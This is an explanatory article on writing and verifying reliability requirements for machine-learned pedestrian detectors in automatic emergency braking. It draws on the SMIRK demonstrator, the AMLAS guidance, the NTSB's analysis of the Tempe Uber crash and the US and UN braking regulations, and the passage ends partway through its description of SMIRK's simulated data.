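# Specifying and verifying reliability requirements for machine-learned components in safety-critical systems

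## What is a reliability requirement for a machine-learned component?

A machine-learned component is a part of a system, such as the object detector in a car, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data instead of from a programmer working to a specification. Its reliability requirement states what it must deliver and how dependably. Engineers need this requirement when the component is part of a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure can injure or kill. An example is "The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres." A statement like "The detector shall work well in rain" is too vague to qualify, because nobody could say which detectors comply. A requirement is machine-verifiable when a program can decide, by proof or by a statistical test, whether a component meets it, and most learned components have no machine-verifiable requirement.

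### The braking example

Several research groups have studied this problem using pedestrian detection for automatic emergency braking, which is a good example because it has few parts. A forward-facing camera delivers, say, ten images a second. A learned pedestrian detector processes each image separately and outputs the places where it detects a person. A tracker links detections of the same person over time to estimate that person's position and speed. A brake controller, an ordinary hand-written program, calculates how long the car will take to reach the person and commands braking when that time gets too short. A frame is one image together with the detector's output for it.

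Published systems vary this layout. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator that runs only in a driving simulator and uses radar for tracking. When the radar track implies a collision in under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the learned detector. The car brakes only if the detector finds a pedestrian and two further checks agree. One check is a second learned model that rejects images unlike the training data; the other is a set of hand-written rules, such as one that rejects pedestrians detected in mid-air. An object that the radar misses never reaches the detector. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler arrangement with no tracker, in which the detector feeds a programmed brake controller directly.

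The detector takes in a grid of pixel values, 752 by 480 in SMIRK, and outputs a list of rectangles, or boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. SMIRK uses YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf neural network that divides the image into cells, predicts candidate boxes for each cell and discards near-duplicates. The engineers set a threshold, and the system ignores every box that scores below it. Borg and colleagues chose 0.448, the value that kept false alarms to about one per thousand development images.

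### Counting a detector's errors

Whether a predicted box is correct depends on how well it covers the person. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right shares 3,000 pixels with it. Together the boxes cover 5,000 pixels, so the ratio is 0.6. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the ratio drops to 2,000 over 6,000, or 0.33. A common rule, also used in SMIRK, is to accept a box if the ratio is at least 0.5.

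A missed detection (a false negative) is a pedestrian for whom the detector reports no acceptable box. A false alarm (a false positive) is a reported box that matches no pedestrian. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector finds. Say a small test set contains five pedestrians and the detector produces six boxes, here in order of confidence:

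| Confidence | What the box covers | Precision down to this row | Recall down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | pedestrian | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | pedestrian | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | traffic cone | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.60 | pedestrian | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.35 | shadow | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.20 | pedestrian | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector reports the first four boxes. It finds three pedestrians, misses two and raises one false alarm, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 finds a fourth pedestrian but adds a second false alarm. Average precision summarizes the whole table in one number. It is the sum of the precision values at each row where a new pedestrian is found, divided by the total number of pedestrians, with a pedestrian the detector never finds counting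 as zero: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5 = 0.68. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve first. Average precision is a fair way to compare detectors but a poor basis for a requirement, because it combines results from all thresholds and a car runs at only one.

Borg and colleagues report results on images that a separate team used for verification, with pedestrians up to 80 metres away. The detector alone made 151,976 correct detections, 330 false alarms and 210 misses. Adding the model that rejects unfamiliar images cut false alarms by a factor of about fourteen, to 23, and raised misses by about the same factor, to 2,972. The images came from a simulator, with clear daylight and at most one pedestrian in view, so the results don't show how well the system would perform on a real street. They do show how much one design decision can change the balance between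 the two kinds of error.

Engineers state false alarms per image rather than as a percentage of opportunities, because an image contains endless places where no pedestrian stands and no box appears, so true negatives can't be meaningfully counted. Not every false alarm counted this way corresponds to wrong braking. In one of SMIRK's test images, the predicted box overlaps a real pedestrian by only 0.4, so it is scored as an error, although braking for that person would be correct. Such a box apparently counts as both a false alarm and a miss, since the correct detections and misses in the published tables always add up to the number of pedestrians.

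### From hazard to component requirement

Safety engineers start from the harms a system could cause. In the order given in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), they identify hazards, judge how likely and how serious each one is, decide on safeguards, and then write safety requirements for the system and its parts. Design and implementation follow, then verification and validation, and then monitoring once the system is in use.

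The SMIRK team's hazard analysis identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated failing to brake as more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake in that case, whereas the driver can do almost nothing when the car brakes by itself. They concluded that the requirements on the learned component had to address both hazards.

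They derived one system requirement, a statement about what must hold when the whole system operates, from the hazards: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They then split this into component requirements, which state what one part must deliver at its own inputs and outputs. The "if" half requires the recognition component to identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates less than four seconds to a collision, and the "only if" half requires it to reject input that does not resemble its training data. Numerical limits, such as the 7% limit on misses within 50 metres, make both requirements testable.

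Verification checks a component against its stated requirement, while validation checks that the requirement and the system suit the real purpose. A project needs both. SMIRK's requirements, for example, cover only upright pedestrians, so a detector that cannot detect someone lying in the road could pass every verification test, and only validation could reveal the gap. Machine-learning engineers also use the term "validation data" for the images they consult while tuning a model, but that tuning is part of development and is neither verification nor validation in the safety engineer's sense.

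### Domain assumptions, specification and requirement

A component can meet its requirement perfectly while the system still does harm. The standard account of how this happens comes from Zave and Michael Jackson, who published it in 1997 as *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. They separate three kinds of statement. The requirement R describes the world as people want it to be: the vehicle does not hit pedestrians. The domain assumptions D describe the world as it is regardless of what the machine does, for instance how well tyres grip the road. The specification S describes what the machine must do at its interface with the world. The three have to stand in this relation:

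D, S ⊨ R

D and S together entail R if the requirement holds whenever the assumptions are true and the machine meets its specification. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) writes E for the assumptions and insists that R must follow with no further knowledge of the environment, so that no premise stays hidden. His example is a lift whose control program can only switch a motor and read sensors. The program relies on facts about the lift to bring the car to the right floor, such as the car halting 8 inches after the motor switches off, so the argument must include those facts.

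Braking works the same way. Let R be the requirement that a car travelling at 70 km/h stops before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its lane. Let S be the specification that the system commands full braking within half a second of the camera images showing a pedestrian in the lane 40 metres ahead or nearer. R follows from S only if D includes the assumptions that a pedestrian at 40 metres shows in the images and that the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², a plausible figure for dry asphalt. The car then covers 9.7 metres during the half-second and v²/2a = 23.6 metres while braking, so it stops after a little over 33 metres. On a slippery road that halves the deceleration, the total is 57 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian even though the system met S.

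Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a real failure of this kind, in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. The braking logic may have been based on the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. But an aircraft that is aquaplaning moves along the runway without its wheels turning.

Bennaceur and colleagues apply the relation to a learned detector by searching for conditions in which it fails to hold. In a driving simulator, they varied pedestrian size, clothing, crossing direction and weather. The car failed to brake properly for some children, for some people crossing from left to right and in some bad weather. Engineers can respond to such a failure by improving the system (S), restating what they want from it (R) or narrowing the conditions in which they claim it works (D). Bennaceur and colleagues take failure in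 extreme fog as a sign that D was badly specified. Changing D is often legitimate, but it is also the easiest response, because it leaves the detector unchanged and passes the problem to whoever has to keep the car out of the fog.

The entailment is all or nothing, so it fits a learned detector badly. Programmers can write down the brake controller's part of S and meet it every time, but any detector will miss some people, so its part of S has to take the form "in at least X per cent of cases". Van Lamsweerde notes that arguments from specification to requirement become much more complicated once they involve percentages, and that there is little support for making them.

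### Two meanings of reliability

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) describes reliability in the general sense as how dependably a system or one of its parts does its job in a stated environment. People measure this in two ways, which can give different results.

One measure of reliability is a failure rate, such as missed pedestrians per thousand encounters or per hour of driving. A failure rate depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. The other measure is stability, which is how well performance holds up when the scene changes. Hu and colleagues study stability under changes such as frost, blur and altered brightness.

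Detector A might miss 1% of pedestrians in both clear weather and fog, while detector B misses 0.1% in clear weather and 5% in fog. Where 2% of encounters happen in fog, B misses about 0.2% overall, a much lower failure rate than A's, though A is far more stable. On a coast where 30% of encounters happen in fog, B misses nearly 1.6% and A still misses 1%, so the change in profile alone reverses their ranking. Stability isn't enough by itself, since a detector that misses half of all pedestrians in every kind of weather is perfectly stable. A stability requirement also still needs a profile. Hu and colleagues define their requirements over a distribution of images and a distribution of how strongly each change affects them, and someone has to choose both.

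The operational profile assigns frequencies to conditions inside the operational design domain, which is the stated set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which the system is meant to work. Engineers write down this part of D first. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small. It allows single-lane rural asphalt roads with clear markings, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, daylight with the sun overhead, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. A real car has to detect when it leaves its domain, and the National Academies point out that it may depend on learned sensing to do so. Errors in detecting fog from camera images can therefore leave the car operating outside the assumed conditions without anyone knowing.

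Engineers gather all of this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Every claim in it needs support, including the claim that the test images represent the domain. Borg and colleagues built their safety case for SMIRK's learned component with a method from the University of York that requires 34 items of evidence, from the hazard-based requirements to logs of erroneous behaviour. It covers use only in the simulator, and they say that nobody should ever install SMIRK in a real vehicle.

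## Why do machine-learned components lack precise requirements?

Machine-learned components lack precise requirements partly because nobody can define some of the things they have to recognise, such as pedestrians. This is the usual explanation, but engineers also let training data stand in for a requirement and accept test scores that leave much of a detector's behaviour unspecified. Sometimes they fail to write down a requirement that they could have stated in one sentence.

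### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

A programmer can write a brake controller from its specification because the time to a collision follows from distance and speed, but no comparable formula identifies the grids of pixel values that show a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, show the limits of describing a pedestrian in words. Anything standing up with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is very probably a pedestrian, but that description leaves out people in wheelchairs and anyone whose head is hidden. "Less than eight feet tall" covers nearly all pedestrians, but also dogs and dustbins. A program couldn't apply the first description without a definition of a leg in pixels, which nobody has.

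Engineers often use machine learning because a function is hard to specify precisely. Salay and Czarnecki propose adding a rule to ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars, that would require engineers to program any function whose safety requirement they can specify completely. Machine learning would be allowed only for the remaining functions, so every learned component would lack a complete specification.

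ISO 26262 assumes complete specifications. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the verification and testing methods it recommends by the strength of each recommendation and found that about half remain usable without a specification (50% for verification and 52% for testing).

Engineers can still write partial requirements without defining a pedestrian, for example that shifting the whole picture one pixel to the right, or adding snow to it, must not change whether the detector finds a pedestrian. They can also set numerical limits, such as SMIRK's 7% limit on misses, which needs only correctly labelled test images to check. People label real street footage by drawing boxes around pedestrians, and the National Academies note that they sometimes leave a box out or put it in the wrong place. If annotators overlook 2% of pedestrians, the measured miss rate doesn't reflect how the detector handles that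 2%. Hu and colleagues avoid the need for a definition by tying the requirement to what people can recognise.

### Training data as the specification

In conventional engineering, each component has a written functional specification. According to the National Academies, training examples serve as the specification for a learned component, and the set "will always be incomplete" because nobody can collect every possible input. The number of possible images of 752 by 480 pixels, with three colour values per pixel from 0 to 255, has about 2.6 million digits. Most would look like noise, but the realistic ones still far outnumber any collection. Engineers therefore have to assume that an input between known examples should get an answer between theirs. The National Academies describe this as a form of smoothness that safety depends on and that some learning algorithms have trouble providing.

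Salay and Czarnecki argue that examples cannot serve as a specification. A specification covers every input of a given kind, possibly infinitely many, but a data set covers only the examples in it. Training a model on a data set also doesn't verify the model, because training makes it agree with the data as far as the model and the algorithm allow. Dangerous situations are also rare. If a child runs out from between parked cars in one frame out of 100,000, a perfectly representative set of a million frames contains ten examples.

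Examples can also fit a rule that nobody intended. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A written requirement to ignore the background would have excluded that rule, but the photographs evidently didn't.

One response is to write requirements for the training data. The National Academies want engineers to state how much data a component needs and along which dimensions it must vary. Salay and Czarnecki ask for such a data specification together with the strongest possible partial specification of behaviour. A program can easily check a requirement such as "at least 5,000 images of children at dusk", but a detector trained on a compliant dataset may still miss children at dusk.

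### Many models fit the same data

Even a large and careful data set does not determine a single model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images with the same program, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from a shared, pretrained starting point. Then they tested all the copies on ordinary images, artificially degraded images, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

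| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation), % | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation), % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images. On pixelated images their accuracy varied about twenty times as much, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of how it would do. Still, average accuracy fell from 76% to 20%, far more than the difference between copies, so choosing the best seed would not have produced a classifier fit for pixelated images. The experiment is best read as a warning about the requirement "at least 75% accuracy on the test set", which all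 50 copies meet and which does not constrain their behaviour on degraded images.

Later work supports the finding but suggests that its size varies widely. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data unless engineers add further assumptions. In their main experiment, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, compared 1,000 medical image classifiers in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. All but two were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group, yet the share of images on which classifiers in a group disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Small test sets explain part of this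 contrast, since accuracy within one ultrasound group differed by as much as 16% without reaching statistical significance. Disagreement also shrank where accuracy improved. On breast ultrasound, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and increased the share of images on which all classifiers in a group agreed by 12.8 percentage points.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) is more reassuring. It concludes that even when many models predict reoffending equally well, their predictions can largely overlap, so they may disagree much less than worst-case analysis suggests. None of these experiments used pedestrian detectors, so we can only guess how much two equally accurate detectors would differ in fog.

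D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating the expected behaviour explicitly and testing for it, for instance by measuring performance separately for each subgroup or under each kind of image damage. On this view, underspecification results largely from incomplete requirements, and better ones would reduce it. Underspecification also means that a test result applies only to the trained copy that was tested, so a team that retrains its detector, even on the same data, has to test it again.

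### Scores that treat all errors alike

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them within 20 metres of the car. Detector A misses 50 people, all more than 60 metres away. Detector B also misses 50, all within 20 metres. Both have a recall of 0.95, and if their confidence scores follow the same pattern, they also have the same average precision. But Detector A will usually get more chances to detect the people it missed as the car approaches, while Detector B misses half of the people in the most immediate danger.

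Training has the same defect. The National Academies point out that learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over the whole training set, although errors do much more harm in some scenarios than in others. Cost-sensitive learning corrects for this by giving the more harmful errors more weight, but someone first has to decide, for example, that missing a pedestrian at 15 metres is fifty times as bad as missing one at 70 metres. That decision is a safety requirement, and teams can avoid making it by relying on a benchmark score.

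### No line of code to point to

A programmer can point to the lines of SMIRK's hand-written logic that reject a pedestrian detected in mid-air, but nobody can point to the weights that make a neural network detect children. Tracing requirements to code is a normal part of software verification, but the National Academies warn that it may not be sufficient for learned components.

To estimate how much this matters, Salay and Czarnecki repeated their count for a component that has a specification but whose workings nobody can interpret. Only 26% of the recommended verification methods still apply, because so many depend on people reading and understanding the implementation, but 97% of the testing methods do. The lack of traceability therefore makes it hard to confirm a requirement by inspection, but it hardly affects testing and doesn't explain why nobody wrote the requirement.

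### What practitioners report

People who build these systems also say that requirements go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners from companies such as Volvo, Scania and Zenseact, along with three researchers. They use "requirements debt" to mean requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated and that a team leaves for later.

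Saeeda and Abraham found several ways in which a gap builds up between written requirements and the system. A team retrains a model, and the requirements no longer match what it does. A new camera has a different range or resolution, but nobody updates the test documents. A perception system begins to predict where people will walk, but nobody writes down how early or how accurate the prediction must be. One engineering manager also said that crash-avoidance tests, once set only by the European rating programme Euro NCAP, now vary from country to country. Saeeda and Abraham attribute the gap more to models and documents changing at different speeds than to negligence.

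The interviewees also differed in how they judged test scores. A machine-learning engineer's main requirement was that any loss of performance be "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". A solution architect described calculating accuracy for each scenario and taking the worst. The architect's rule is much closer to a safety requirement, because the engineer's rule could let a team accept more missed children in return for fewer missed cyclists without having agreed which matters more.

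This evidence is limited because Saeeda and Abraham built their interview guide around evolving requirements, so they were likely to hear about them. Many of the remarks they quote describe changing technology, and the link to outdated requirements is their own interpretation. They also didn't count how many requirements in a real project were out of date. Still, the study identifies a problem that better definitions wouldn't solve, since a precise requirement can become outdated as easily as a vague one.

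### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The operator behind the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down towards her phone. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the car's own data to reconstruct what the system had made of the pedestrian:

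| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
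| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. It predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary.

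The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from such a person's measured speed that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. In one passage, the NTSB attributes even the misclassification to the absence of a crosswalk. Its later analysis instead says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assume they might jaywalk. This later account fits the description of the software better.

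A correct prediction would have left the car ample room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of collision and travelling at about 45 mph. Stopping in that distance takes an average deceleration of 2.7 m/s², and the system could brake at up to 7 m/s². The system detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. After that second, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, since the design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe.

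Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and Uber's training prepared them for it. So the people running the tests knew that pedestrians crossed there, but the software made no provision for it. The missing requirement was also easy to state: "Predict the path of every moving object from its past positions, whatever its current classification." Engineers could write this requirement and test software against it without defining "pedestrian".

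Uber made this change after the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its revised software, the system classified the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is Uber's own result, and the revised software included other changes, so it doesn't show how much the new path prediction achieved by itself.

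### Requiring the detection of every obstacle

Engineers who can't define "pedestrian" precisely can try to write the requirement without it. Salay and Czarnecki suggest replacing "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" with "detect obstacles within 10 metres". The new requirement is stronger, since every pedestrian is an obstacle, and they argue that engineers could specify it precisely and meet it with lidar, radar and ordinary signal processing. They concede that it fails when the car has to identify an obstacle, such as when it can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must choose between them.

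A car that brakes for every obstacle will brake for a cardboard box or a drifting plastic bag, and hard braking can itself cause a crash. SMIRK would behave this way if it relied on its radar alone, which would violate the "only if" half of its system requirement. Engineers could reduce these false alarms by setting a minimum obstacle size, but it would have to be low enough that the car still brakes for small children.

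Range also matters. With the braking figures used earlier for dry asphalt, a car can stop within 10 metres only at speeds up to about 33 km/h. At higher speeds it has to react to obstacles further away, including some that will have left its lane by the time it arrives. The software therefore has to predict where each obstacle is going. Uber's system failed at this prediction, although it had detected an obstacle more than five seconds ahead.

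The false-alarm rate may be tolerable at low speed. Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay, together with its other changes, had not increased false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and the car in Tempe had been going nearly twice that fast.

### Specifying the system instead

Seshia and colleagues argue that engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole system even where they cannot specify the component's. For example, the requirement "The vehicle does not hit pedestrians" refers to people and cars on a road, and it is much easier to determine whether a car has hit someone than whether a grid of pixels shows a person. In a simulator, a program can check for collisions automatically because the simulator keeps track of where everyone is.

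Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue similarly that because safety requirements concern objects, distances and changes over time, a learned component should report its results in those terms. Besides a label such as "pedestrian", the component should report how uncertain it is, how long the result remains valid and under what conditions it should be trusted, and it should be able to answer "unknown". They would let language models draft such interface descriptions if something else checks the drafts.

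An explicit "unknown" might have helped in Tempe. Uber's software had a category for unidentified objects, but it assumed they were stationary even though it had failed to recognise them. A written interface would have forced someone to decide what the planner should do with an object of unknown type and speed.

Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda without experiments. They acknowledge that the link between sensor data and concepts such as "pedestrian" often remains incomplete in open environments. Moving the requirement to the system also leaves the detector without a target of its own. A team that knows the car must not hit anyone still doesn't know whether its detector may miss a person in one frame out of ten, or how many frames in a row it may miss.

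## How does a system requirement become a requirement on the detector?

Regulators test pedestrian braking on whole cars, so the law sets a requirement for the system, and engineers must work out what the detector has to do. They have systematic methods for this, but most of the numbers in the published examples come from precedent or judgement rather than from a calculation of the risk to pedestrians.

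### What the law requires of the car

The US rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks. Systems "must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness" and brake for them at up to 45 mph, according to the agency's summary, quoted in BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*. Braking for pedestrians must work from 6.2 mph upwards, and the car must avoid a collision in the standard tests, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*. In one test, an obstruction hides a pedestrian who is about to cross. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in that scenario.

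Carmakers don't have to comply yet. The original deadline for large manufacturers was September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. The extension is only a proposal, though some headlines, such as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, present it as final. The carmakers' trade association is also challenging the rule in court, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes the case as on hold while the government reviews the rule.

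UN Regulation No. 152, the equivalent that the European Union and Japan apply, is already in force. Testers drive the car towards a dummy pedestrian in daylight at speeds up to 60 km/h. The car has to avoid the dummy at the lower speeds, but at the higher speeds it may hit it at a reduced speed. A car can still pass if no more than a tenth of the pedestrian runs fail.

Both regulations test whether, or how hard, the car hits the dummy. Neither sets a miss rate for the detector, and very different detectors could pass. With the braking figures used earlier, a car at 45 mph needs about 35 metres to stop. Suppose one detector first finds people at 80 metres but misses them in every other frame, and another first finds them at 45 metres but never misses them after that. At ten frames a second, the first detector has more than twenty frames in which to find the pedestrian before the car must brake,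 so both cars stop in time.

### Allocating the requirement

The University of York's method, which the SMIRK team followed, sets out the steps from the system to the component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, illustrate it with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They draw on an example that Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues worked out in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020). Combining the two gives this sequence:

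| Step | Requirement at the crossing |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The car stops at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. |
| Allocation to the detector | When the car is 50 metres away, the detector identifies people on or close to the crossing in their correct position. |
| Performance | The detector places each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position and identifies anyone present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. |
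| Robustness | The detector performs as required in the defined range of lighting and whatever the person's pose. |
| Data | The images include a sufficient range of environmental conditions from the operational design domain. |

The process starts with hazards, and Hawkins and colleagues want the system requirement derived from them to state how much risk is acceptable. AMLAS doesn't supply that level, but engineers can take it from an existing system, a standard, or the judgement of experts and users.

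Engineers then allocate part of the system requirement to the learned component. At this stage the requirement describes what the component has to do, without referring to neural networks or test scores. The allocation depends on what else could prevent the harm. If a conventional component provides redundancy by doing the same job in a second way, the learned component's requirement can be less demanding.

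How much redundancy helps depends on how engineers combine the components' outputs. Suppose radar and camera each independently miss 2% of pedestrians. A car that brakes when either one reports a pedestrian misses 0.04%, whereas a car that brakes only when both do misses about 4%. SMIRK brakes only when both agree, so its radar protects against ghost braking but makes missed pedestrians more likely. The detector's allowed miss rate must therefore be lower.

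A human can also provide a fallback, and Hawkins and colleagues say the allocation should reflect this, including people's tendency to rely too much on automation. The Tempe operator was looking down, which shows why engineers should not count on a human fallback without evidence that people will perform it. For ghost braking, there may be no fallback. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports a federal investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle in the road. In some cases, the truck stopped completely in its lane.

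### Making the requirement measurable

Engineers next turn the allocated requirement into properties they can measure on the model's outputs. Hawkins and colleagues always require two kinds of requirement, performance and robustness. Performance requirements specify quantities such as accuracy or position error. Under robustness requirements, the model must still perform well on inputs that differ from its training data, for example because of flooded roads or a failing sensor. Robustness here is close to reliability in the sense of stability.

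Engineers have considerable freedom in turning "in their correct position" into a number. Gauerhof and colleagues chose 50 cm on the ground, while the AMLAS guidance also offers a limit of 5 pixels. On SMIRK's camera, 5 pixels correspond to about 6 cm sideways at 10 metres and 45 cm at 80 metres, so the pixel limit is far stricter than the 50 cm limit for nearby pedestrians. The 50 cm limit is closer to what the brake controller needs, but it does not specify whether it applies across the road, along it or both. This matters because a single camera measures distance along the road much less precisely than sideways position.

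The chosen measures must also reflect that some errors are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, since a model can meet the target for that measure and still behave in unintended ways.

Engineers should then validate the component requirements before testing a model against them. Domain experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate the system with a component that meets them exactly and see whether the car behaves safely. Simulation is more informative because it can expose requirements that are too weak. If a simulated detector with position errors of up to 50 cm leads the car to brake too late, training a model to meet that requirement will not ensure that the car brakes in time.

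Requirements on the data come last and are of four kinds. Relevant data match the intended use, such as by showing the road from the height of a car's camera. Complete data cover the conditions in the domain. Balanced data contain enough of each important group. Accurate data have correct labels, which requires rules for doubtful cases. For example, a position limit of 50 cm means little until annotators know which point on a person counts as the position. The AMLAS guidance suggests using the part of the body closest to the roadway.

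Some data requirements remain too vague for a program to check. The SMIRK team noticed that "sufficient" in Gauerhof and colleagues' requirement had no definite meaning and replaced it with "complete". Data can be complete in a simulator with a fixed list of conditions, but no collection of street images covers the full range of real weather.

### SMIRK's requirements and where the numbers came from

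SMIRK is the best place to see the whole process, because Borg and colleagues published the requirements, the data and the test results. To the two general requirements described earlier, on identifying pedestrians and rejecting unfamiliar input, they added six performance requirements, four of them about detection errors:

- The component identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
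- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It raises false alarms in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame.

The other two requirements are that the component place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position and process at least ten images a second. Four robustness requirements cover pedestrians within 50 metres. The component must work in every situation in the operational design domain, and it must find upright pedestrians regardless of their pose, size and appearance. None of these four includes a numerical target for performance.

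The 93% comes from the example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues confirmed in a feasibility analysis, and later in system tests, that SMIRK could achieve it, but they did not show that it was high enough. An earlier study by Henriksson and colleagues inspired the limits on misses and false alarms, and the 50 cm comes from Gauerhof and colleagues.

The time figures have a firmer basis. The team took the four-second threshold from an earlier pedestrian-braking design and checked it against braking distances at different speeds. At 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range. But a pedestrian running towards the car at nearly 15 km/h reaches the radar's threshold about 94 metres away, so the numerical requirements don't cover the first moments of that encounter.

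### The simulated data and the check for unfamiliar input

The team generated all its images in a commercial simulator, Pro-SiVIC. Eight human figures each walked or ran through 616 scripted scenarios, which varied speed, direction and distance from a stationary car. Five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, crossed the road in another 100 scenarios. The simulator supplied exact labels, which avoided the annotation errors found in real footage.

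The team split the figures between data sets to keep the tests independent. It developed the component with a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes, a man in a suit and a cylinder. The separate verification team tested the component with a woman in a suit, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

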